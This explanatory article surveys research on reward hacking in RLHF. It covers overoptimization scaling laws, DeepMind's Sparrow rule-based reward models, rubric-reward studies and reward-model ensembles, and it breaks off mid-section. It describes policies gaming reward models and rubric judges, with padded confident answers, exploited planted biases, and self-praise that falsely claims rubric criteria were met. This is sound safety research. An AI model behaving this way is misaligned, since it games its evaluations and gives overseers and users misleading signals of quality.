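# Google DeepMind's research on making reward models harder to hack

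## What is a reward model, and how does a language model come to exploit it?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Companies that build chatbots use it in place of human judges because training produces far more answers than they could pay people to read. Their language models first learn to predict text from the web and then to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

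The reward model is imperfect, and a language model trained against it for long enough learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the score rises because of the reward model's errors while the answers don't improve on what the score is meant to measure. Since 2022, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published several attempts to make reward hacking harder, all built on the same basic setup. Some split the judgement into written rules, some pool or merge several reward models, one changes how the language model learns from the scores, and some train the reward model to ignore features such as length.

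### From preferences to scores

A reward model is trained on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the response a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another language model. In *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on merging reward models, a large language model labeled pairs of summaries. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

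To get from labels to scores, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the probability that response 2 beats response 1 depend only on the difference between their scores, r₂ and r₁, through the logistic function:

P(2 beats 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁)))

Equal scores give 50%. A 1-point lead gives 73%, a 2-point lead gives 88%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

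Only differences between scores count, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change how well they fit the labels. A more serious problem is that a label records which response won but not why. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a network that rewards length will predict many of the labels correctly, and the formula doesn't penalize it for relying on length.

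### Two ways of using the score

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, because it can be treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It starts out identical to the supervised fine-tuned model, called the reference policy, and the distance between the two is a rough measure of how much optimization the policy has undergone. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence. To compute it, researchers sample responses from the policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference policy, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, a typical response from the policy is about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start.

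The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training at all. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. A standard formula gives the KL divergence that this selection produces:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8 that is 2.079 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats, and for N = 64 it is 3.17 nats, so sampling eight times as much adds less than 2 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is tight when each response is so improbable that N draws almost never include the same one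 twice.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. Its usual objective is

maximize: average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

where λ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. With a high λ the policy stays close to where it began and gains little reward, and with a low one it may travel a long way. The distances are of another order from those of best-of-N: Ramé and colleagues plot reinforcement learning runs that extend to hundreds of nats.

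### What hacking looks like

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, gave the field its standard picture of what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model. Measuring true quality throughout many training runs would have taken too many human labels, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the proxies, on 90% of those labels. This let them optimize a policy against a proxy as hard as they liked and score the result with the gold model.

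One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists answers that best-of-N picked for it using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | A remark that things full of holes serve for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
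| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between N = 10 and N = 100, the search replaces the right answer with a fluent sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score nearly quadruples. This is a small example of reward hacking. The last row also calls for caution, because the gold model rates the pothole above the sponge, which few people would. The trend for a single prompt is noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

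Overoptimization is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In slides for a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes runs that look healthy because the training reward is still climbing, even though separate evaluations have already peaked and begun to drop. He says the typical symptoms are long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before, and sometimes repeated rare words that trigger a quirk in the reward model.

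### The standard curve

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows a simple curve. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the reference policy. Then

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how steeply quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down afterwards. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2, which is 4 nats, and falls to zero at d = 4, which is 16 nats. Reaching 16 nats by sampling is impractical because it would take some 24 million responses per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually, losing its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N.

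Gao and colleagues also interpret the two coefficients using a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting for a high score selects partly for noise, in proportion to the variances. When noise and quality vary equally, half of every point gained is real. That shortfall shows up in α, but it can't make quality fall, because under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means at least somewhat higher quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality, and most of β, to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the point at which it helps.

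The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Its coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, with β falling as the proxy grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL. The reinforcement learning formula implies an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot hold there. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, so comparing two reward models at equal KL is meaningful only if both were used with the same algorithm.

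Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Overoptimization evidently occurs in these methods too. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted their results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

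Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the best achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, the labels contain no more information for further optimization to use. They checked the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy. If the law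 holds more widely, adding labels helps only slowly, because the 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

### Drift, noise and the limits of the KL penalty

DeepMind's papers work mainly on two causes of hacking, both described by Ramé and colleagues. One is distribution shift, the difference between the responses in the reward model's training data and those it has to score later. The preference data are fixed and often come from other language models, and each training step moves the policy further from them. On unfamiliar text, reward models can become badly calibrated and give more extreme scores, which push the policy further in the same direction. Reward models that score familiar text similarly also begin to score unfamiliar text differently from one another. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of the responses in a dialogue assistant's preference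 data had a list format, with similar rates among preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of the assistant's responses had that format with several of their reward models.

The other cause is label noise. Raters tire, misunderstand the task, or rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. They also differ in taste. Ramé and colleagues cite a 72.6% agreement rate between labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. A reward model that fits such labels closely will learn errors that affect even familiar responses. The decline can also occur without noise. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment labelled every pair consistently, and the curve still turned down.

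The KL penalty is the standard defence against both, and it corrects neither. The objective with the penalty has an exact solution, which Beirami and colleagues use as their starting point:

best policy(response) ∝ reference policy(response) × exp(reward / λ)

If two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one by a single point, the best policy with λ = 0.5 produces the overrated response e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A deserved point would have the same effect, so raising λ reduces the influence of the reward model's correct judgements as well as its errors. This is why Ramé and colleagues warn that a strong penalty can leave the policy undertrained. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly note that the policy should move away from the reference wherever the improvement is real.

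Gao and colleagues' measurements agree with the algebra. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

A more direct way to address drift is to periodically collect new labels on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Assuming the coefficients stay constant from round to round, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining doesn't recover what the reward model loses to noise in α. It also requires paying raters repeatedly, and most of DeepMind's methods are designed to produce a more robust reward model from existing labels.

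Any such method can "fix" reward hacking in three senses. It can give better responses at a given KL, move the peak to a higher KL so that developers can train for longer before quality falls, or remove the decline entirely. In the best-of-N formula, a smaller β achieves the first two, but quality still eventually declines as long as β is above zero. An experiment that ends at a modest KL may be unable to distinguish a method that removes the decline from one that only delays it to a higher KL than the experiment reached.

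## Does judging a response against separate written rules make the reward harder to cheat?

Preference labels don't record the rater's reasons, and DeepMind first tried to address this by asking raters narrower questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, described Sparrow, a chatbot built from DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, Chinchilla. The team wrote 23 rules for good conversation and had people judge responses against each rule separately. They then trained one reward model to predict those judgements and another to predict ordinary preferences.

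Glaese and colleagues mainly wanted to build a safer and more useful chatbot, and their experiments are only indirectly relevant to reward hacking. DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), describes Sparrow as a research model and its rules as preliminary.

### How Sparrow learned the rules

The rules are short instructions in plain English. For example, Sparrow must not make threats, insult people or pretend to be human. Other rules cover potentially harmful advice. DeepMind wrote the rules after studying earlier research on the harms of language models and consulting experts.

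Participants supplied the training data through two tasks. In one, they compared several responses to the same message and chose the one they liked best. DeepMind included some responses that cited evidence from a web search and some that didn't, so the choices also gave information about when an answer needs a source. In the other task, called adversarial probing, each participant received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had.

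Naming a rule lets people collect training examples by trying to make the model break it. Language models seldom make threats in normal conversations, so a random sample has few examples of the failures that a classifier most needs to recognise. Someone who spends a whole conversation trying to provoke a threat produces either a violation or a near miss, and the classifier can learn from both.

The rule reward model is a fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla. It is called "rule-conditioned" because it takes the text of one rule as input along with the dialogue, and it returns the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. This lets one network cover all 23 rules, and examples collected for one rule can improve its accuracy on another.

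The preference reward model is separate and doesn't receive the rules. Glaese and colleagues trained it on the participants' comparisons and added randomly chosen responses as distractors that should lose. All the real candidates in a comparison answer the same message, so relevance rarely decides the winner, and a reward model trained only on such comparisons may never learn that relevance matters. A policy could then score well by giving the same polished, agreeable answer to every message. Distractors help prevent this, and they take little effort to add because nobody has to label them.

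Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the sum of the preference score and the rule score, both normalized to a common scale. Participants keep comparing the updated Sparrow's responses and probing it, which adds training data for both reward models.

### One broken rule among 23

The 23 rule scores have to become a single number, and Glaese and colleagues combined them one way in training and another way when Sparrow answers users. For answering, they used a form of best-of-N called reranking, which selects the candidate response with the highest value of

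σ(p − p̄) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × c₂₃)^(1/23)

Here p is the candidate's preference score, p̄ is an average preference score, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The first factor is the estimated probability that a rater would prefer this candidate to an average one. Each c is the estimated probability that the candidate complies with one of the 23 rules, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities. The training reward uses their arithmetic mean and adds it to the preference score, whereas reranking multiplies the two factors.

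| Rule scores | Geometric mean (reranking) | Arithmetic mean (training) |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.01, the rest at 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Two at 0.01, the rest at 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| One at 0.000001, the rest at 1 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| All 23 at 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the rule model gives a 99% probability that the response breaks one rule, yet the arithmetic mean is the same as for a response with a very small probability of breaking each rule. Raising the 99% further would hardly change the mean, because breaking one rule can lower it by at most 1/23, or about 0.043.

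The preference score, by contrast, has no upper limit. Suppose that the average rule score varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.05. After normalization, a near-certain violation lowers the rule score by about 0.86 standard deviations, and a preference score one standard deviation higher more than offsets that. The 0.05 is an invented figure, but whatever the true spread, training on the sum of the two scores favours breaking a rule whenever doing so raises the preference score enough, even if the increase comes from an error in the preference model.

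Reranking is stricter than the training sum, but the 23rd root softens its penalty for breaking rules. Without the root, the candidate in the first row would keep only 0.01 of its score and would hardly ever win. With the root it keeps 0.82, and a preference lead of 0.45 points is enough to beat a rule-abiding candidate of average appeal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose a response with that lead only 61% of the time. However, because σ never exceeds 1, no candidate with this violation can beat a rule-abiding one that is at least 1.51 points above average, whereas the sum used in training sets no such limit.

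A drawback of the geometric mean is that the whole score drops if the rule model is confidently wrong about a harmless response, so the method depends on the rule model being well calibrated near zero. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a log-sigmoid transformation of rewards that researchers proposed in 2024 uses the same idea.

### What the tests of Sparrow found

Glaese and colleagues compared the rule-conditioned model with a general classifier that had no specific rule to apply. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless dialogue, where 0.5 is chance. The rule-conditioned model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-conditioned model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it.

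Raters also agreed more when applying a specific rule (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when judging harm in general (0.37). This helps because noisy labels are one of the two causes of hacking that Ramé and colleagues describe, but plenty of noise remains. An AUC of 0.85 means that the model ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order, and a policy under training can exploit these errors.

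In the main safety test, participants tried to make the trained Sparrow break its rules and succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often. People judged whether a rule had been broken, so the improvement can't come merely from the policy learning to exploit the rule model's errors.

Training on the preference score alone raised the rate of rule violations. People can like responses that the rules forbid. For instance, someone who describes their symptoms may be very pleased with a diagnosis, even though a rule forbids medical advice.

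The gains varied by rule. On several rules, including those against stereotypes and against medical and legal advice, reinforcement learning added nothing to what reranking already achieved. Glaese and colleagues suspect that the preference model was responsible, because it tended to favour answers with evidence, and medical advice breaks the rule even when it cites a source. Successful attacks on some rules were also rare, which left the rule model few violations to learn from. They also note that an objective combining many rules with preferences can improve on one at the expense of another, because the arithmetic mean lets a gain on one offset a loss on another.

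On Winogender, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype, the bias score rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10. Neither reward model could prevent this, because each scores one dialogue at a time. A habit of making every nurse female becomes visible only across many dialogues, each of which may be unobjectionable.

As a defence against reward hacking, Sparrow's design has two main strengths. Each rule score measures something narrower than general quality, so it has less room to depend on irrelevant features. Adversarial probing also adds examples of failure that ordinary preference data would lack. But the probers look for messages that provoke bad responses, while training pushes the policy toward responses that score well. A response that breaks a rule in a way the rule model misses enters the data only if a prober happens to elicit it.

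Glaese and colleagues compared finished versions of Sparrow and didn't design their experiments to track quality as optimization increases. The experiments therefore can't show whether written rules make quality peak at a higher KL, let alone prevent the decline that follows. Fresh data from successive versions of Sparrow probably helped as well. Gao and colleagues' calculation predicts a gain from retraining a reward model on the current policy's responses, with or without rules, and the Sparrow results don't separate that gain from the benefit of the rules.

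### Policies that game a rubric

Later studies of written criteria track quality during training, and most find that it declines. They use rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria, usually written for one prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted share it marks as met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents this as a generalization of training on problems with checkable answers, where correctness is the only criterion. None of these studies tests Sparrow, whose 23 rules apply to every conversation, unlike most rubrics.

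In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of experiment that is missing for Sparrow. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and an independent judge not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. The independent judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the independent score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary reward models.

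Yang and colleagues propose ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. On the science questions, this reduced the loss from 21.5 points to 18.0 and 16.4, respectively. Dropping criteria mostly reduced the later decline, since the peak was only about 2 points higher and came at about the same step.

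Many of the undeserved points come from mistakes by the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and calculated the share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so most of the policy's apparent new progress late in training was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

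Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit when the response met only some of a criterion's requirements. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the response didn't state, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. A judge can't make the first kind of mistake when a rule has a single requirement, such as Sparrow's ban on threats, but it can still make the other two.

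How soon a policy learns to exploit a weakness in the reward seems to depend on what good answers already look like. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested which biases a policy would learn to exploit by adding 0.5 to the rubric score of any response with a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise, a blessing or a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

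The policy began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 on an instruction-following dataset, where successful early responses were slightly more likely than others to contain them. On medical questions, where successful responses were less likely to contain them, this took until step 460. The other runs broadly fit this pattern, though six runs are too few to establish it firmly. If it holds, a policy first finds the biases that resemble quality, which are also the hardest to notice.

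Self-praise did the most damage on the medical questions. The trained policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before any training. Policies also learn something like self-praise without a planted bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for, and the judge could still give such responses high scores. A revised prompt required the judge to give no credit for these claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. In one regrading, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of that drop may reflect a stricter judge.

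A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the untrained model with the policy trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

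The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can mislead. Many of Sparrow's rules are prohibitions, so they create the opposite incentive. A policy could satisfy most of them by saying very little, and the preference score has to counteract that.

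### Adding criteria up, or requiring them together

The closest later test of Sparrow's arithmetic mean is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which kept the criteria fixed and changed only how their scores were combined. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, and evaluated it on HealthBench. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training, called coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria that training never used, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

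The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score much higher after losing its central advice and gaining an irrelevant term.

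The alternative is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the response meets all of them. If the policy meets each criterion independently, the expected credit for a group is its weight times the product of the probabilities. In a group of three, guaranteeing one criterion adds at most 81% of the group's weight if the other two are each met 90% of the time, but at most 4% if each is met 20% of the time, so an easy criterion adds almost nothing when the others are rarely met. As with Sparrow's geometric mean, improving the weakest criterion in a group raises the reward most, whereas in a plain sum with equal weights, the same improvement to any criterion has the same effect.

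Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, and a stronger KL penalty helped only once it had stopped the policy from learning. These comparisons suggest that summing the scores causes much of the harm. But having the judge give one overall score for the whole checklist recovered slightly more than grouping did, nearly 40%, so strict grouping may not be the best replacement.

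The harm also depends on the subject. In creative writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on the plain sum to the untrained model. One weak element may not spoil a story the way a missing emergency referral spoils medical advice.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also departs from a plain sum by handling critical violations, such as endless repetition or a switch of language, separately. The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, both better than the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Part of that gap arises because the untrained model answers cautiously and leaves out much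 of what the rubrics require. The method also adds up the scores of the two to five groups for each prompt, so a policy can still fail one group completely and make up the points in the others.

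## Does combining the scores of several reward models prevent hacking?

An ensemble combines several reward models' scores for the overall quality of a response, whereas Sparrow's designers split that judgement into many narrower ones. If the models make different mistakes, a response that exploits an error in one will get low scores from the others. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles improved the responses and delayed the decline in quality, but the policies still found features that every model overrated.

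### Equally accurate models that disagree

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task.

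The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. For both, the reward models learned from human preferences. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model estimates whether a summary is consistent with its article.

The 25 models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so accuracy alone gave no reason to choose one over another. The XL models agreed with the human label on 71.4% of TL;DR pairs on average, with a standard deviation across models of 0.8 points. For Helpfulness, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

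In best-of-N sampling, reward models often disagree about which output is best, especially when they come from different pretraining runs. When two XL reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 40% of the time. Two models that shared a pretraining run agreed 57% of the time. For Helpfulness, the rates were 44% and 55%. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

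Different choices do no harm if several candidates are equally good, so the scores that models give one another's choices are more informative. On TL;DR, picking the best of 64 summaries instead of a random one raised the score by 2.21 points according to the XL model that did the picking, 1.96 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 according to models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. At base size, about a fifth disappeared, so larger models didn't solve the problem.

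Eisenstein and colleagues call reward models underspecified because the preference data are compatible with many different models, which behave alike on data similar to the preference data and differently elsewhere. Reinforcement learning makes the differences larger. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the policy and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different pretraining runs.

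### Why the pretraining run matters

The five-by-five design tests a suspicion from earlier work at DeepMind. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to use disagreement within an ensemble to choose which summaries people should compare. If the members disagree about a pair, its label is presumably informative. Every member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and its own resampling of the training data.

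After 4,096 comparisons, reward models trained on the pairs that caused the most disagreement among the ensemble's members were no more accurate than models trained on random pairs. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and used its predictions as the ground truth for calculating the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error, and the members were often wrong without disagreeing.

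Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues could check this by comparing two types of ensemble, each with five members. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, while each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different pretraining run. Models from different runs agreed with each other less than models from the same run, which supports the suspicion. But even models from different runs share an architecture, a source of web text and a set of preference labels.

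### Making the scores comparable

The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. This doesn't matter when using a single reward model, but it can make a combined score meaningless.

Suppose that model 1 gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0, while model 2 gives them 0 and 2. If model 2 adds 10 to both, its scores become 10 and 12. The minimum for each response is then model 1's score, and A wins. If model 1 adds 10 instead, the minimum is always model 2's score, and B wins. The winner depends on a constant that training doesn't determine. The median has the same problem, and so does the standard deviation, because the constants change how far apart the models' scores are. The mean avoids this problem, because adding a constant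 to one model's scores raises every response's mean equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the training objective:

penalty = η × (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)²

with η = 0.01. Scores of 1 and −1, 2 and 0, or 101 and 99 fit a pair equally well, but their penalties are 0, 0.04 and 400, so training favours scores centred on zero, and all the models end up with roughly the same reference point. The XSum/NLI models didn't need this correction, because they learned from labels on single examples and had no free constant.

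*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Without the penalty, a large standard deviation may only reflect different constants.

### Four rules for combining scores

Eisenstein and colleagues compared four ways to combine the scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. When one model gives an unusually high score, the last three give a lower combined score than the mean. The table applies all four to invented scores from five reward models.

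| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 8.0, −0.5, −0.6, −0.4, −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A single large error puts the second answer ahead of the good one under the mean, but not under the other three rules. The third answer wins under all four rules because of a shared error, a mistake that all the models make in the same direction.

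### Better responses and a later decline

For the main evaluation, Eisenstein and colleagues used a reward model based on T5-XXL, which is larger than any of the models in the ensembles. They calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which this larger model scored the new response above one from the reference policy. On TL;DR with the best of 64 summaries, the win rate was 85.3% on average for a single XL reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble that used the mean, and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. On Helpfulness with the best of 32 responses, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

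The rule for combining scores mattered less than the type of ensemble. With XL pretrain ensembles on TL;DR, the four rules scored between 88.3% and 90.0%, and the minimum scored lowest. The more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models on TL;DR, perhaps because those models individually made larger errors.

The gains from an ensemble look less impressive next to those from a larger model. Five large models have 3.9 billion parameters in total, somewhat more than one XL model. As a pretrain ensemble, they had a win rate of 85.0% on TL;DR, almost the same as the XL model's 85.3%. On Helpfulness, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 79.2% against 77.9%. An ensemble therefore seems most useful to a developer who already uses the largest reward model available.

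Reinforcement learning is a harder test than best-of-64 sampling, which moves the policy only about 3 nats of KL from where it started. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies roughly to convergence at several values of λ, the coefficient of the KL penalty. The table gives the T5-XXL judge's average score on Helpfulness for policies trained with base-size reward models. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores. The rows run from weakest to strongest optimization.

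| λ | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three policies perform almost equally well. As the penalty weakens, allowing stronger optimization, the single model's policy peaks at λ = 0.1 and then deteriorates quickly. The pretrain ensemble's policy keeps improving until λ = 0.05 and reaches a higher peak. It then declines too, but much less.

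Ensembling looked more effective with the XL reward models. At the weakest penalty tested, λ = 0.01, the score of the pretrain ensemble's policy was still rising, while that of the single model's policy had already begun to fall. The ensemble may have prevented overoptimization, or the experiment may have ended before overoptimization began.

A second evaluation suggests that the first was too favorable. The T5-XXL model used in the first learned from the same preference data as the reward models it was evaluating, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on those data, to choose between responses. They ran each comparison eight times in each order and took the majority vote. Ensembles again did better than single models, although the two types of ensemble didn't differ significantly in best-of-N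 on Helpfulness. Under reinforcement learning, the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking than the T5-XXL one, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the reference policy's responses and the preference data. They found five such differences and measured each during training, using large-size reward models. In every case, the policy trained on a pretrain ensemble changed in the same way as policies trained on its individual members.

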